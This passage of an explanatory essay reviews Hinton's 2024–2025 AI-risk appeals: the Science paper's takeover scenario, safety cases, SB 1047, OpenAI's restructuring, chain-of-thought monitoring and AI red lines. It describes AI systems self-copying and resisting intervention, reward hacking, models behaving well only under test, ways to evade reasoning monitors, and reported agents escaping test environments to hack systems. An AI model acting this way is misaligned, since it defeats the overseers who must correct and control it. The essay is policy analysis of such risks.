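2. The system finds that harmful means serve its goal. It could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and form alliances with people or with other AI systems.
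3. The system protects itself from interference. It could copy itself across servers as computer worms do, or exploit security flaws that it had earlier written into other people's software.
4. People try to intervene and fail.

A boat-racing game provides a small example of step 1. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who disagree with most of the paper's policies, describe it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The designers rewarded an AI player for hitting targets along the course, so it learned to circle the same few targets forever without finishing the race. Nobody was hurt, and the designers could switch it off. The danger begins when a system is capable enough to carry out steps 2 and 3.

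Bengio and colleagues also describe how the same result could come about without any plotting. If AI workers become faster and cheaper than people, a company that still pays staff to check every AI decision will lose business to one that does not. Armies and governments face similar pressure. Each would gradually hand over authority for sensible reasons, until AI systems filled critical roles and nobody could easily take them back. Bengio and colleagues shortened this passage for the journal. According to extracts in the forum post *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, institutions in the printed version give up these roles "in the name of efficiency", and that passage no longer mentions competition forcing them to do so.

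"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" says that unchecked AI development "could culminate" in a large-scale loss of life and the "marginalization or extinction of humanity", but gives no probability. The University of Oxford, whose researchers were among the co-authors, said in its press release that there was "a very real chance" of this, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

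### Why safety research and regulation fall short

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" cited an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Hinton and his co-authors did not expect the remaining safety problems to go away as models improved. More computing power makes a model more capable, but it can also make it better at exploiting weaknesses in a test. They admitted that they did not know whether technical work could solve the problems in time.

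They divided the work into nine problems. Five need breakthroughs before anyone can build reliably safe AI:

- Oversight and honesty: Researchers need ways to check AI output that still work when a system can produce false but convincing answers.
- Robustness: AI systems must behave predictably in situations that their training did not cover.
- Interpretability and transparency: Researchers must learn how large models work inside, since they can so far test them only by trial and error.
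- Inclusive development: Developers need methods to reduce bias and to take account of the values of the many groups that AI will affect.
- Emerging challenges: Researchers should prepare for failures they have seen only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a system that takes control of its own reward signal.

The other four would help governments regulate AI, or limit the damage if safety measures fail:

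- Evaluating dangerous capabilities: Testers need to discover what a model can do, and ideally to predict it before training.
- Evaluating alignment: Testers need to know whether a model would use a dangerous ability, even if it behaves better during a test than outside it.
- Risk assessment: Analysts must learn to estimate the danger a model poses in a real society with all its weak points.
- Resilience: Societies need tools to detect and withstand AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological threats and influence campaigns.

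The problems depend on one another. The authors expected capable AI systems to eventually get around human-built defences. Defenders would then need powerful AI of their own, which they could not rely on until researchers had learned to make it safe.

The authors made a similar complaint about governments. China, the United States, the European Union and Britain had all introduced guidelines or rules by May 2024, which the authors called important first steps. But many of the rules were voluntary, covered only some countries, or left out military AI and systems still in development. The University of Oxford compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion, which is 670 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, since the FDA oversees most of what Americans eat and every medicine they take, but $10 million is a small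 fraction of what one large training run costs.

### One third of the research budget

In their best-known demand, Bengio and colleagues ask large technology companies and public funding bodies to "allocate at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to the R&D challenges the paper identifies and to "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". They describe this amount as "comparable to" these organizations' funding for AI capabilities.

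If a company spent $6 billion a year on AI research and development, including $120 million (2%) on safety, it would have to raise safety spending to $2 billion, nearly 17 times as much, to comply. If it spent the other $4 billion on making its models more capable, safety would still get only half as much, which is a loose sense of "comparable". The amounts would match only if the company spent $2 billion on capabilities and the remaining $2 billion on something else, such as adapting its models for particular customers.

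Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, noted that Hinton and Bengio had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one, which would mean $3 billion in the example. The paper's figure therefore looks like a compromise, at least for Hinton. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and co-author, called one third "the minimum". The authors do not explain how they arrived at the fraction.

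The demand would also be hard to check. Much research makes a model both safer and easier to sell, such as work that teaches it to follow instructions. Our example company could find several hundred million dollars of such work in its existing budget and relabel it as safety research. An auditor could check the spending against the list of nine problems, but "ethical use" is broad enough to cover much more. The authors only "call on" companies to spend the money, and none of the legal powers they propose would make a company do it.

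### Expert institutions and mandatory assessment

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" directs most of its remaining demands at governments. It calls for national institutions that have strong technical expertise, can act quickly, and help negotiate international agreements. It would spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from the bureaucracy, and reserve the closest scrutiny for the few frontier systems, which companies train on billion-dollar supercomputers.

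"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" also calls for governments to make risk assessment compulsory, with consequences for developers who fail it. At the time, companies could mostly choose which tests to run and report the results shortly before release. The authors wanted regulators to require much deeper access for external auditors, from the start of a model's development. "White-box" access lets auditors examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Fine-tuning access lets them check whether a little extra training brings out an ability that ordinary questions did not. Auditors would test whether a model could break into computer systems, copy itself without help, make pandemic pathogens widely accessible or do other dangerous things.

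Even with such access, testers can miss dangerous abilities. A test can show that a model has one, but a failed attempt does not prove that the model lacks it, because the model may succeed with better instructions or new tools. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" therefore argues that governments should not treat a model as safe until someone proves it dangerous.

### Safety cases

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" proposes the safety case, a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Makers of aircraft systems, medical devices and defence software already write safety cases. The company bears the burden of proof, so a regulator can refuse a system because the evidence is weak, without having to show that it is dangerous.

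Suppose a developer wants to release a model that writes and runs software on its own. A customer could use it to attack a power grid. The developer might claim that the model cannot break into a grid operator's network, and support this with results from experts who tried to make it break into a realistic copy of one. A single successful break-in would refute the claim. The developer would then describe safeguards, such as monitoring customers' requests, and estimate what would happen if they failed. Government experts or outside auditors would examine the argument and run their own tests. The government would also decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable, and could hold the developer liable if a safety claim later proved false.

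Hinton and his co-authors thought safety cases could win support even from people who doubt that AI will become very powerful. A safety case for a weak model is easy to make, because the developer only has to show that the model cannot cause serious harm. Sceptics who expect models to stay weak should therefore expect the requirement to impose little burden.

The developer of a very capable model can no longer argue in its safety case that the model is unable to attack a power grid. It must show that the model would not do so or that safeguards would stop it. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" warns that a model might behave well only during tests and that nobody can yet read its inner workings reliably. If this is right, an honest developer could not at present complete a safety case for such a system. A strict regulator would have to refuse permission until research made one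 possible, while a lenient regulator would be approving the system without adequate evidence of safety. The paper does not specify how much doubt a regulator should tolerate, so requiring a safety case could amount to an inspection or a ban.

### If-then commitments

Because laws take years, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" calls on major AI companies to make if-then commitments in the meantime. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to take a specific measure if an AI system shows a specific dangerous ability, called a "red line." The company writes down both the ability and the measure before it knows whether its next model will cross that line.

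A company might promise that if a model breaks into a simulated hospital network without human help in at least two of ten attempts, the company will suspend outside access to the model within 24 hours and move it to storage secure enough to resist a state's hackers. It will restore access only after independent auditors have tried and failed to get past new safeguards. Suppose testers run the ten attempts on a Monday and the model succeeds in three. The threshold was two, so the company suspends access by Tuesday, and managers don't have to decide whether three break-ins are serious. The model stays offline until the auditors are satisfied, even if a competitor releases a similar model that week.

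Hinton and his co-authors wanted companies' commitments to be detailed and independently scrutinised, because a vague promise to "take appropriate measures if serious risks emerge" would leave managers room to argue about what it required. But a company that writes its own rule can also choose an easy test or rewrite the rule when it becomes expensive. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" therefore treats commitments as an interim measure before regulation, and calls for regulators to use the best of them as a basis for standards that bind every company.

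"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" proposed laws with strict requirements that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain milestones and relax if progress slowed. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can support the same law if they agree on the milestones, since those who expect slow progress would not expect the strict requirements to take effect.

### Licences and the power to halt

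The authors wanted governments to have stronger powers over "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as autonomous systems that could escape human control. Governments "must be prepared to" license the development of these systems, restrict their autonomy in key roles, and halt their development and deployment in response to worrying capabilities. Developers would also have to control access to the systems and secure them against state-level hackers. These measures would last "until adequate protections are ready".

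In 2024, Hinton and his co-authors asked governments to build the capacity to halt AI development, but not to halt it that year. The halt they describe would end when a condition is met, not on a set date, which makes it a moratorium, whereas the March 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months. The terms for when the halt would start ("worrying") and end ("adequate") are vague, which leaves the decision to whoever holds the power.

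"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" acknowledges that safety research might fail. If making AI safe remained too difficult, it says, "extreme governance measures" would be needed to stop companies from cutting corners. The paper does not describe these measures, but a long halt to AI development would be an obvious candidate.

### How the forecasts have held up

Spending on training has grown more slowly than the authors assumed. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), published in the same month as the *Science* article, put growth at 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1. The annual tripling they assumed was therefore near the top of the range. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the record cost of a training run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026, whereas tripling every year would have raised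 it almost fortyfold.

Computing power and algorithms have more than made up for this. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, while the *Science* paper's figures for spending and chips imply 4.2 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates for language models, under which the computation needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. This is an improvement of about three to four times a year, against the *Science* paper's 2.5. Multiplying fivefold growth in computation by a threefold gain in algorithms gives combined growth of 15 times a year, compared with 10.5 from the *Science* paper's figures. The estimates cover different periods and use different methods, so the difference is uncertain, but the premise of rapid progress has held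 up well.

The forecast about autonomy has also held up. In 2024 the paper could cite only "limited autonomy" and work under way to extend it. By 2026 companies were running AI agents widely enough for some to cause trouble outside the laboratory, as in the three cases Krueger collected. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* adds the case of a rogue OpenAI agent that got into the data portal of Australia's public healthcare system. Such incidents support the claim that agents can act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. The paper's gravest warning, however, depends on systems that people could not eventually stop, and none of these incidents shows one.

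The premise that safety research is neglected has weakened. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an update from ETO, the research group behind one of the sources for the 1 to 3% figure, found that safety publications rose sharply in 2023 but remained a tiny share of the total. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* looked at every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, and these conferences represent only part of AI research, but 8.3% is still far above the 1 to 3% range. It is also far below a third, though paper counts are a poor guide to budgets, since one large experiment can cost more than a hundred theoretical papers.

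Stanford HAI's *AI Index report* for 2026 found that governance frameworks and evaluation methods were still "struggling to match the pace" of the technology. The *Science* paper made the same criticism in 2024.

### Objections to the argument

Much of the published criticism addresses Hinton's warnings in general rather than this paper. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that critics have mostly written blog posts, opinion pieces and social media messages, and that hardly any scholarly work sets out a systematic case against existential risk. The debate after the preprint fits this description. A week after the preprint's release, Andrew Ng wrote in his newsletter that his greatest fear was that "overhyped risks (such as human extinction)" would help lobbyists pass rules that suppress open-source AI. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio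 amp up x-risk debate* also quotes Yann LeCun, who thought some technology leaders were sincerely worried about existential risk, but wrong.

Bengio answered LeCun in an interview for Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), saying that LeCun was claiming there was no problem, "but he doesn't know". This is a fair reply to someone who is certain that AI is safe, but it does not address Ng's worry about what happens to open-source developers if governments act on a risk that turns out to be small.

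Narayanan and Kapoor make a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster against its developers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They also doubt that a dangerously literal-minded system would ever be allowed to make important decisions. Organisations test a technology on small tasks first, and they would send a robot back for more development if it stole paperclips because somebody told it to fetch them quickly.

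"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" partly answers this, because it anticipates that advanced systems might behave well under test and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they consider it an engineering problem and point out that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. The dispute therefore depends on whether testing improves faster than the models' ability to defeat it. The recent incidents with agents count somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor, since some organisations evidently gave agents access to real systems before the agents had proved reliable.

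The licensing proposal revived the complaint that costly rules favour large companies. In TIME, Bengio called this "completely false", saying that only companies building the largest models would need a licence. Russell called the idea that large companies wanted regulation to shut out small ones "utter nonsense on stilts". He said sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of new cafes and restaurants open every year.

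Bengio has the better argument. The cost of training already keeps most companies away from the frontier, and a licence would add little to a bill of hundreds of millions of dollars. Russell's example of sandwich shops shows that small businesses can survive regulation, but proving that an AI system will not escape human control is harder than passing a food inspection. Bengio's argument depends on the threshold staying high. If a regulator lowered it as cheaper models became dangerous, smaller companies would need licences too.

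Falling costs make this likely. By the paper's figures, better chips and algorithms together make training 3.5 times cheaper every year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2.3 million in three years, which companies and criminals that no regulator is watching could easily afford. Using a model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on benchmarks (standard tests) falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

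Kapoor and Narayanan build on this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They argue that rivals can match the best models within months, so restrictions gain little time unless governments make them ever more intrusive. They favor working on resilience instead, such as by helping hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws or screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also object to restricting companies that build useful tools just because other people might misuse the tools.

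This argument is strong for misuse, because a criminal with a cheap copy can do harm however carefully the original developer behaved. It is weaker for loss of control, where the developer's own system causes the damage and the most capable systems are the most likely to do so. A licence required only for frontier systems would still cover the first system with a new and dangerous ability, before anyone knew how to handle it. The two sides also disagree less than their language suggests, since resilience is one of the paper's nine research problems.

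### Whose consensus?

When the *Science* article came out, Russell described it as "a consensus paper by leading experts" that called for strict government regulation instead of voluntary codes written by industry. The University of Oxford claimed that it was the first time such a large, international group of experts had agreed on priorities for governing the risks of advanced AI. The article is also called a "short consensus paper" in the preprint, but the published abstract, as Bengio and colleagues posted it, omits that phrase and reports "a lack of consensus" about how to manage extreme risks.

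Both descriptions can be true, because the consensus is among the 25 authors. They did not survey their field or invite critics to vote on a draft, and LeCun and Ng would not have signed. Nor were the authors a random sample, since 16 of the 25 worked at four universities (five at Berkeley, four at the University of Toronto, four at Oxford and three at Tsinghua University in Beijing). The Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024) counts five authors, including Hinton, with ties to the Toronto institute.

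The group was still broader than those behind many earlier warnings. Four authors worked at Chinese universities, and others were scholars of law, public policy and history. The agreement is more persuasive because it includes people who had not signed the earlier open letters, such as Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, who told TIME that the paper's cautious optimism suited him better.

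The disclosures in the *Science* version make it hard to accept that the group was independent of industry, although a co-author had listed "no participation from industry" among the paper's attractions in a discussion under the copy of the preprint that Bengio and colleagues posted online. Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Dawn Song was president of Oasis Labs, and Abbeel and Darrell had each co-founded an AI company. Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan took a job there after the manuscript was written. Hadfield had advised OpenAI until 2023. Several authors therefore had money or careers in the industry, although none represented a leading AI laboratory, unlike Altman and Hassabis when they signed the extinction statement. Those ties might have made them go easier on companies, so they give little reason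 to suspect exaggeration.

Experts other than the 25 who wrote the paper support some of its proposals more than others. TIME reported that the preprint's recommendations were not new and closely matched the most popular policies in an expert survey from May 2023. In a later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), more than 60% of experts agreed with the best-supported measures in each of four areas of risk, and the respondents stressed outside scrutiny, early evaluation and transparency. Even Narayanan and Kapoor support whistleblower protections, incident reporting and more money for research on risks. They reject licences for building powerful AI, and they think experts are unlikely ever to agree on how dangerous it is. A government acting on the paper in 2024 could have started with reporting rules and audits and met little expert opposition,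 but introducing licences or the power to halt development would have meant siding with some experts against others.

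## Narrower appeals he backed in 2024 and 2025

Hinton and his co-authors addressed the *Science* paper to governments and companies in general. Between June 2024 and September 2025, he also backed five appeals that asked particular people or institutions for something specific. It was therefore possible to see whether these appeals failed, as some did, whereas nobody can say who would be at fault if the extinction statement came to nothing.

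| Appeal | Date | Hinton's role | Who had to act | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for AI company insiders | June 2024 | Endorser | AI companies | Companies adopt four commitments |
| California's bill SB 1047 | August 2024 | Co-author | The governor and two legislative leaders | The bill becomes law |
| OpenAI's restructuring | April 2025 | Signatory | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | OpenAI's nonprofit keeps control and existing safeguards survive |
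| Monitoring the written reasoning of AI models | July 2025 | Endorser | Frontier AI developers | Developers test how far they can monitor it and publish the results |
| International red lines for AI | September 2025 | Signatory | Governments | An agreement is in operation by the end of 2026 |

Hinton also signed smaller appeals, such as Fathom's *The Merits of SB 813*, a letter supporting another Californian AI bill.

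### Protection for company insiders

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The practice became public in May 2024. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. Hinton had left Google the year before but did not sign as a former employee.

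The signatories' argument begins with what the companies know and outsiders do not. Developers hold unpublished information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. They had only weak duties to share it with governments, and none to share it with the public. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower law helps little, because it protects people who report illegal acts and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

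1. The company will not forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding money or shares they have already earned.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

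Suppose an engineer learns that her company skipped a safety test. If the company has an adequate anonymous channel, she has to try it before publishing anything confidential; otherwise she can go straight to the public. This gives a company that fears leaks a good reason to build the channel.

The promise not to punish leaks is the hardest one for a company to accept, because the employee judges whether the other channels have failed, and she may be mistaken about the danger or reveal a security flaw that attackers can use. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily but did not say who decides what is necessary. Their fear of retaliation was evidently real, though, since all four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

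OpenAI had already told former staff in May that it would not enforce the ban on criticism, so the letter did not cause that change. The company later published its policy on raising concerns. No leading developer appears to have adopted all four commitments, and the protection Californian employees now have comes from a later state law.

### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, in February 2024. According to the State Senate, one of the bill's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit that published the extinction statement.

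The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. That is ten times the level of computation that GPT-4 had been the first to pass. It also covered versions of those models that somebody had retrained at a cost of more than $10 million, if the retraining took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. In the form that the legislature passed, developers had to:

- write a safety protocol, publish a version of it and follow it
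- protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely
- assess before release whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours
- leave employees free to report dangers

Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would have let the attorney general sue developers who broke the rules. It would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster open to start-ups and researchers.

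In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, dated 7 August 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig urged Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both legislative chambers to support the bill. They called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that it required no licence or government permission to train or release a model and relied on companies' own assessments of risk. Three months earlier, in *Science*, Hinton had called for governments to judge developers' safety cases and be ready to license the most capable systems. The bill asked for much less, and he presumably backed it because it had a chance of passing.

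He supported the bill again in September, when employees of AI companies published a statement in favour of it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) lists him among the signatories. Some of the others worked at OpenAI, which opposed the bill.

The professors answered two objections in particular. Some investors had called the dangers "science fiction scenarios". The professors replied that companies which believed this should not mind being held accountable for preventing them. This reply overlooks the cost of audits and lawyers, which a company pays whether or not a disaster happens. Opponents also said that start-ups would leave the state. The professors answered this objection much better, pointing out that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they had their headquarters, and that few start-ups could spend $100 million on training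 a model.

That answer does not help a start-up that builds on somebody else's model. Meta and other companies publish some of their models for anyone to download and alter, and they cannot shut down those copies or control how people use them. A developer worried about lawsuits might stop publishing, and small companies and universities would lose models they could never afford to train. The day before the professors' letter, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would harm open-source development and academic research. The professors did not address this argument, which was the best one against the bill.

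The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, eight business groups and think tanks then asked Newsom to veto the bill, predicting that it would do "everything to undercut" California's lead in AI. The bill's supporters included more than 70 academics and 120 employees of frontier companies, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post also quotes the bill's sponsors as saying that 77% of California voters supported it.

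Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that it could give the public a false sense of security because it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored where people used a system, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks, while a small one could make sensitive decisions without meeting any. He said he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

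Newsom's point about small models has some merit, since training costs fall so fast that a fixed threshold of $100 million would soon miss dangerous systems. But that is a reason for a wider law, and his veto left California with none of the bill's protections. His complaint that the bill ignored how models are used is fair for harms such as a biased loan decision, but weaker for a model that can help design a pathogen, because that ability is dangerous wherever the model is deployed.

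The professors had predicted that a veto would look worse within a year, once more capable models arrived. That prediction is only half confirmed. More capable models did arrive, and by 2025 OpenAI rated its newest models' potential for biological misuse as high, according to the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. But no catastrophe of the kind the bill described had followed. The appeal failed, although California passed a narrower law in 2025.

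### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Donations of $130.5 million were not enough, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit controlled this subsidiary, and a cap limited investors' profits. An early investor who put in $10 million under a cap of 100 times the investment could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

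In late 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit. The new corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would receive shares in it and spend its money on health, education and science.

Hinton signed *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter of April 2025 to Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They had the legal power to intervene because OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and held its assets in California. The other signatories included nine former OpenAI employees besides the lead signatory, Page Hedley, and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. They asked the attorneys general to put 13 questions to OpenAI, to stop the restructuring as planned and to preserve six safeguards:

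- Profit remains subordinate to the charitable purpose.
- OpenAI's leaders have a duty to that purpose which the attorneys general can enforce.
- Investors' profits stay capped.
- Most board members are independent.
- Any AGI belongs to the nonprofit.
- OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first.

The legal duty matters most to the argument. Under the old structure, an attorney general could sue the directors on the public's behalf if they put profit ahead of safety. In a public benefit corporation, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they stand to gain financially if the company favours profit.

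Earlier challengers had mostly argued about price. A coalition of more than 50 Californian nonprofit leaders wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to receive adequate compensation, and Elon Musk had offered $97.4 billion for its assets. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* points out that Hinton and the other signatories opposed the deal at any price. They compared it to a nuclear safety nonprofit selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

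OpenAI argued that it needed enormous sums and that investors wanted ordinary shares, which all its competitors could offer. Some investors had insisted on a right to their money back if the structure did not change. A nonprofit that firmly controlled a company that had fallen behind would have little influence on AGI. The signatories replied that OpenAI had not explained why lifting the profit caps also required ending nonprofit control. OpenAI later gave Bonta part of an explanation, conceding that the nonprofit's oversight had itself deterred investors, according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*. The concession supports OpenAI's financial argument, but it also supports the signatories' view that the oversight was a real constraint.

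On 5 May 2025, within weeks of the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The letter probably helped, but nobody can say how much, because Musk was also suing OpenAI and both attorneys general were already examining the plan. Hedley discussed the change later in May with Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*. In August Hinton joined more than 100 signatories of another letter, announced by Encode (2025), asking OpenAI to be more open about the terms.

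OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, and neither attorney general went to court to stop it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the new public benefit corporation. Under OpenAI's agreements with the two states, these directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. A committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model.

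OpenAI removed its profit caps, and the Foundation gave up its claim to everything above them. The Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, but a new contract extended them to models built after AGI, until 2032.

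The signatories therefore got what they asked for on control, but not on profits or on who owns AGI. That control may be weaker than it looks, because almost the same people sat on both boards at the start and would have had to overrule themselves.

### Monitoring what models write as they reason

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) is addressed to frontier AI developers and concerns a more technical problem. Most of its 41 authors worked at AI companies or at the British government's AI Security Institute. Hinton is one of its four "expert endorsers", along with Ilya Sutskever.

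Many recent AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second AI system can read these steps and flag signs of bad intent. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or ask a person to review it. In some tests, models wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before they misbehaved.

The transformer, the design used by nearly all frontier models, gives a technical reason to expect useful evidence in the text. It passes information through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a piece of text, and a long series of dependent steps does not fit into one pass. The model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in the next pass, as a person uses paper for long division. Planning a sophisticated cyberattack probably takes many such steps, so some of the plan should appear in the text.

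Four developments could spoil this:

- Training that rewards only correct answers may let the text drift away from readable English.
- Developers may train models to write reasoning that looks harmless, which would teach them to hide the rest.
- Training the final answers to look good may change the reasoning too, because the same parts of the model produce both.
- New designs may let models reason in internal numbers without writing anything down.

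Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create tests of how well a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, to publish the results in the documents released with new models, and to consider them when training and releasing models. If a model's score dropped during training, for example, the developer might go back to an earlier version.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" includes the main arguments against its own proposal. A model may do its harmful reasoning internally and write something innocent, so a clean chain of thought is poor evidence of safety. Models that know about the monitor may learn to evade it. A firm promise to preserve today's readable reasoning could also rule out better methods, such as training a model to reason more safely. The paper therefore allows developers to sacrifice some monitorability if they gain enough safety elsewhere. That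 is sensible advice, but it means a developer can ignore a bad score and still claim to have followed the paper. Outsiders can easily check only whether developers publish the scores.

Researchers quickly took up the request for tests. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025) proposed easy-to-run measures of legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning a reader needs). Any capable language model can do the scoring. OpenAI published a larger set of tests in December 2025. The hard part will come when a developer has to choose between a more capable model and one whose reasoning people can read.

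### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Three nonprofits organised it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. Hinton was among about 200 prominent people who signed at launch, and the number has since passed 300. The signatories urged governments to agree on international red lines for AI, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

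Here a red line is a prohibition, whereas in the *Science* paper it triggered a promise the company itself had made. The organisers' examples cover both forbidden uses, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and forbidden behaviour, such as a system copying itself without human authorisation. They want a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it. National governments would turn the treaty into law and punish violations.

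But the signatories endorsed no particular red line and left the choice to scientists and diplomats. CAIS had similarly left remedies out of its 2023 statement to gain signatures. The call sets a precise deadline without specifying what must be agreed by then. A treaty that only kept AI away from nuclear launch decisions could arguably satisfy it, although the United States and China had already agreed on that principle in 2024 and such a treaty would do nothing about systems that escape human control.

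Most sceptics doubted that the great powers would agree to anything. According to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*, neither the United States nor China was likely to slow down to enact red lines. Days after the appeal's launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government totally rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported that staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the appeal but their chief executives did not. All three had signed the much vaguer extinction statement.

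The organisers answer that rivals have made such agreements before. Their best example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, but it is a worse precedent than they suggest because it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. AI is probably closer to the biological case, since software is easier to hide than a stockpile of nerve gas, although the biggest training runs need data centres that are hard to conceal.

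Governments acted in 2026, partly because of incidents. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, 128 of 194 speakers in the General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. The Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents.

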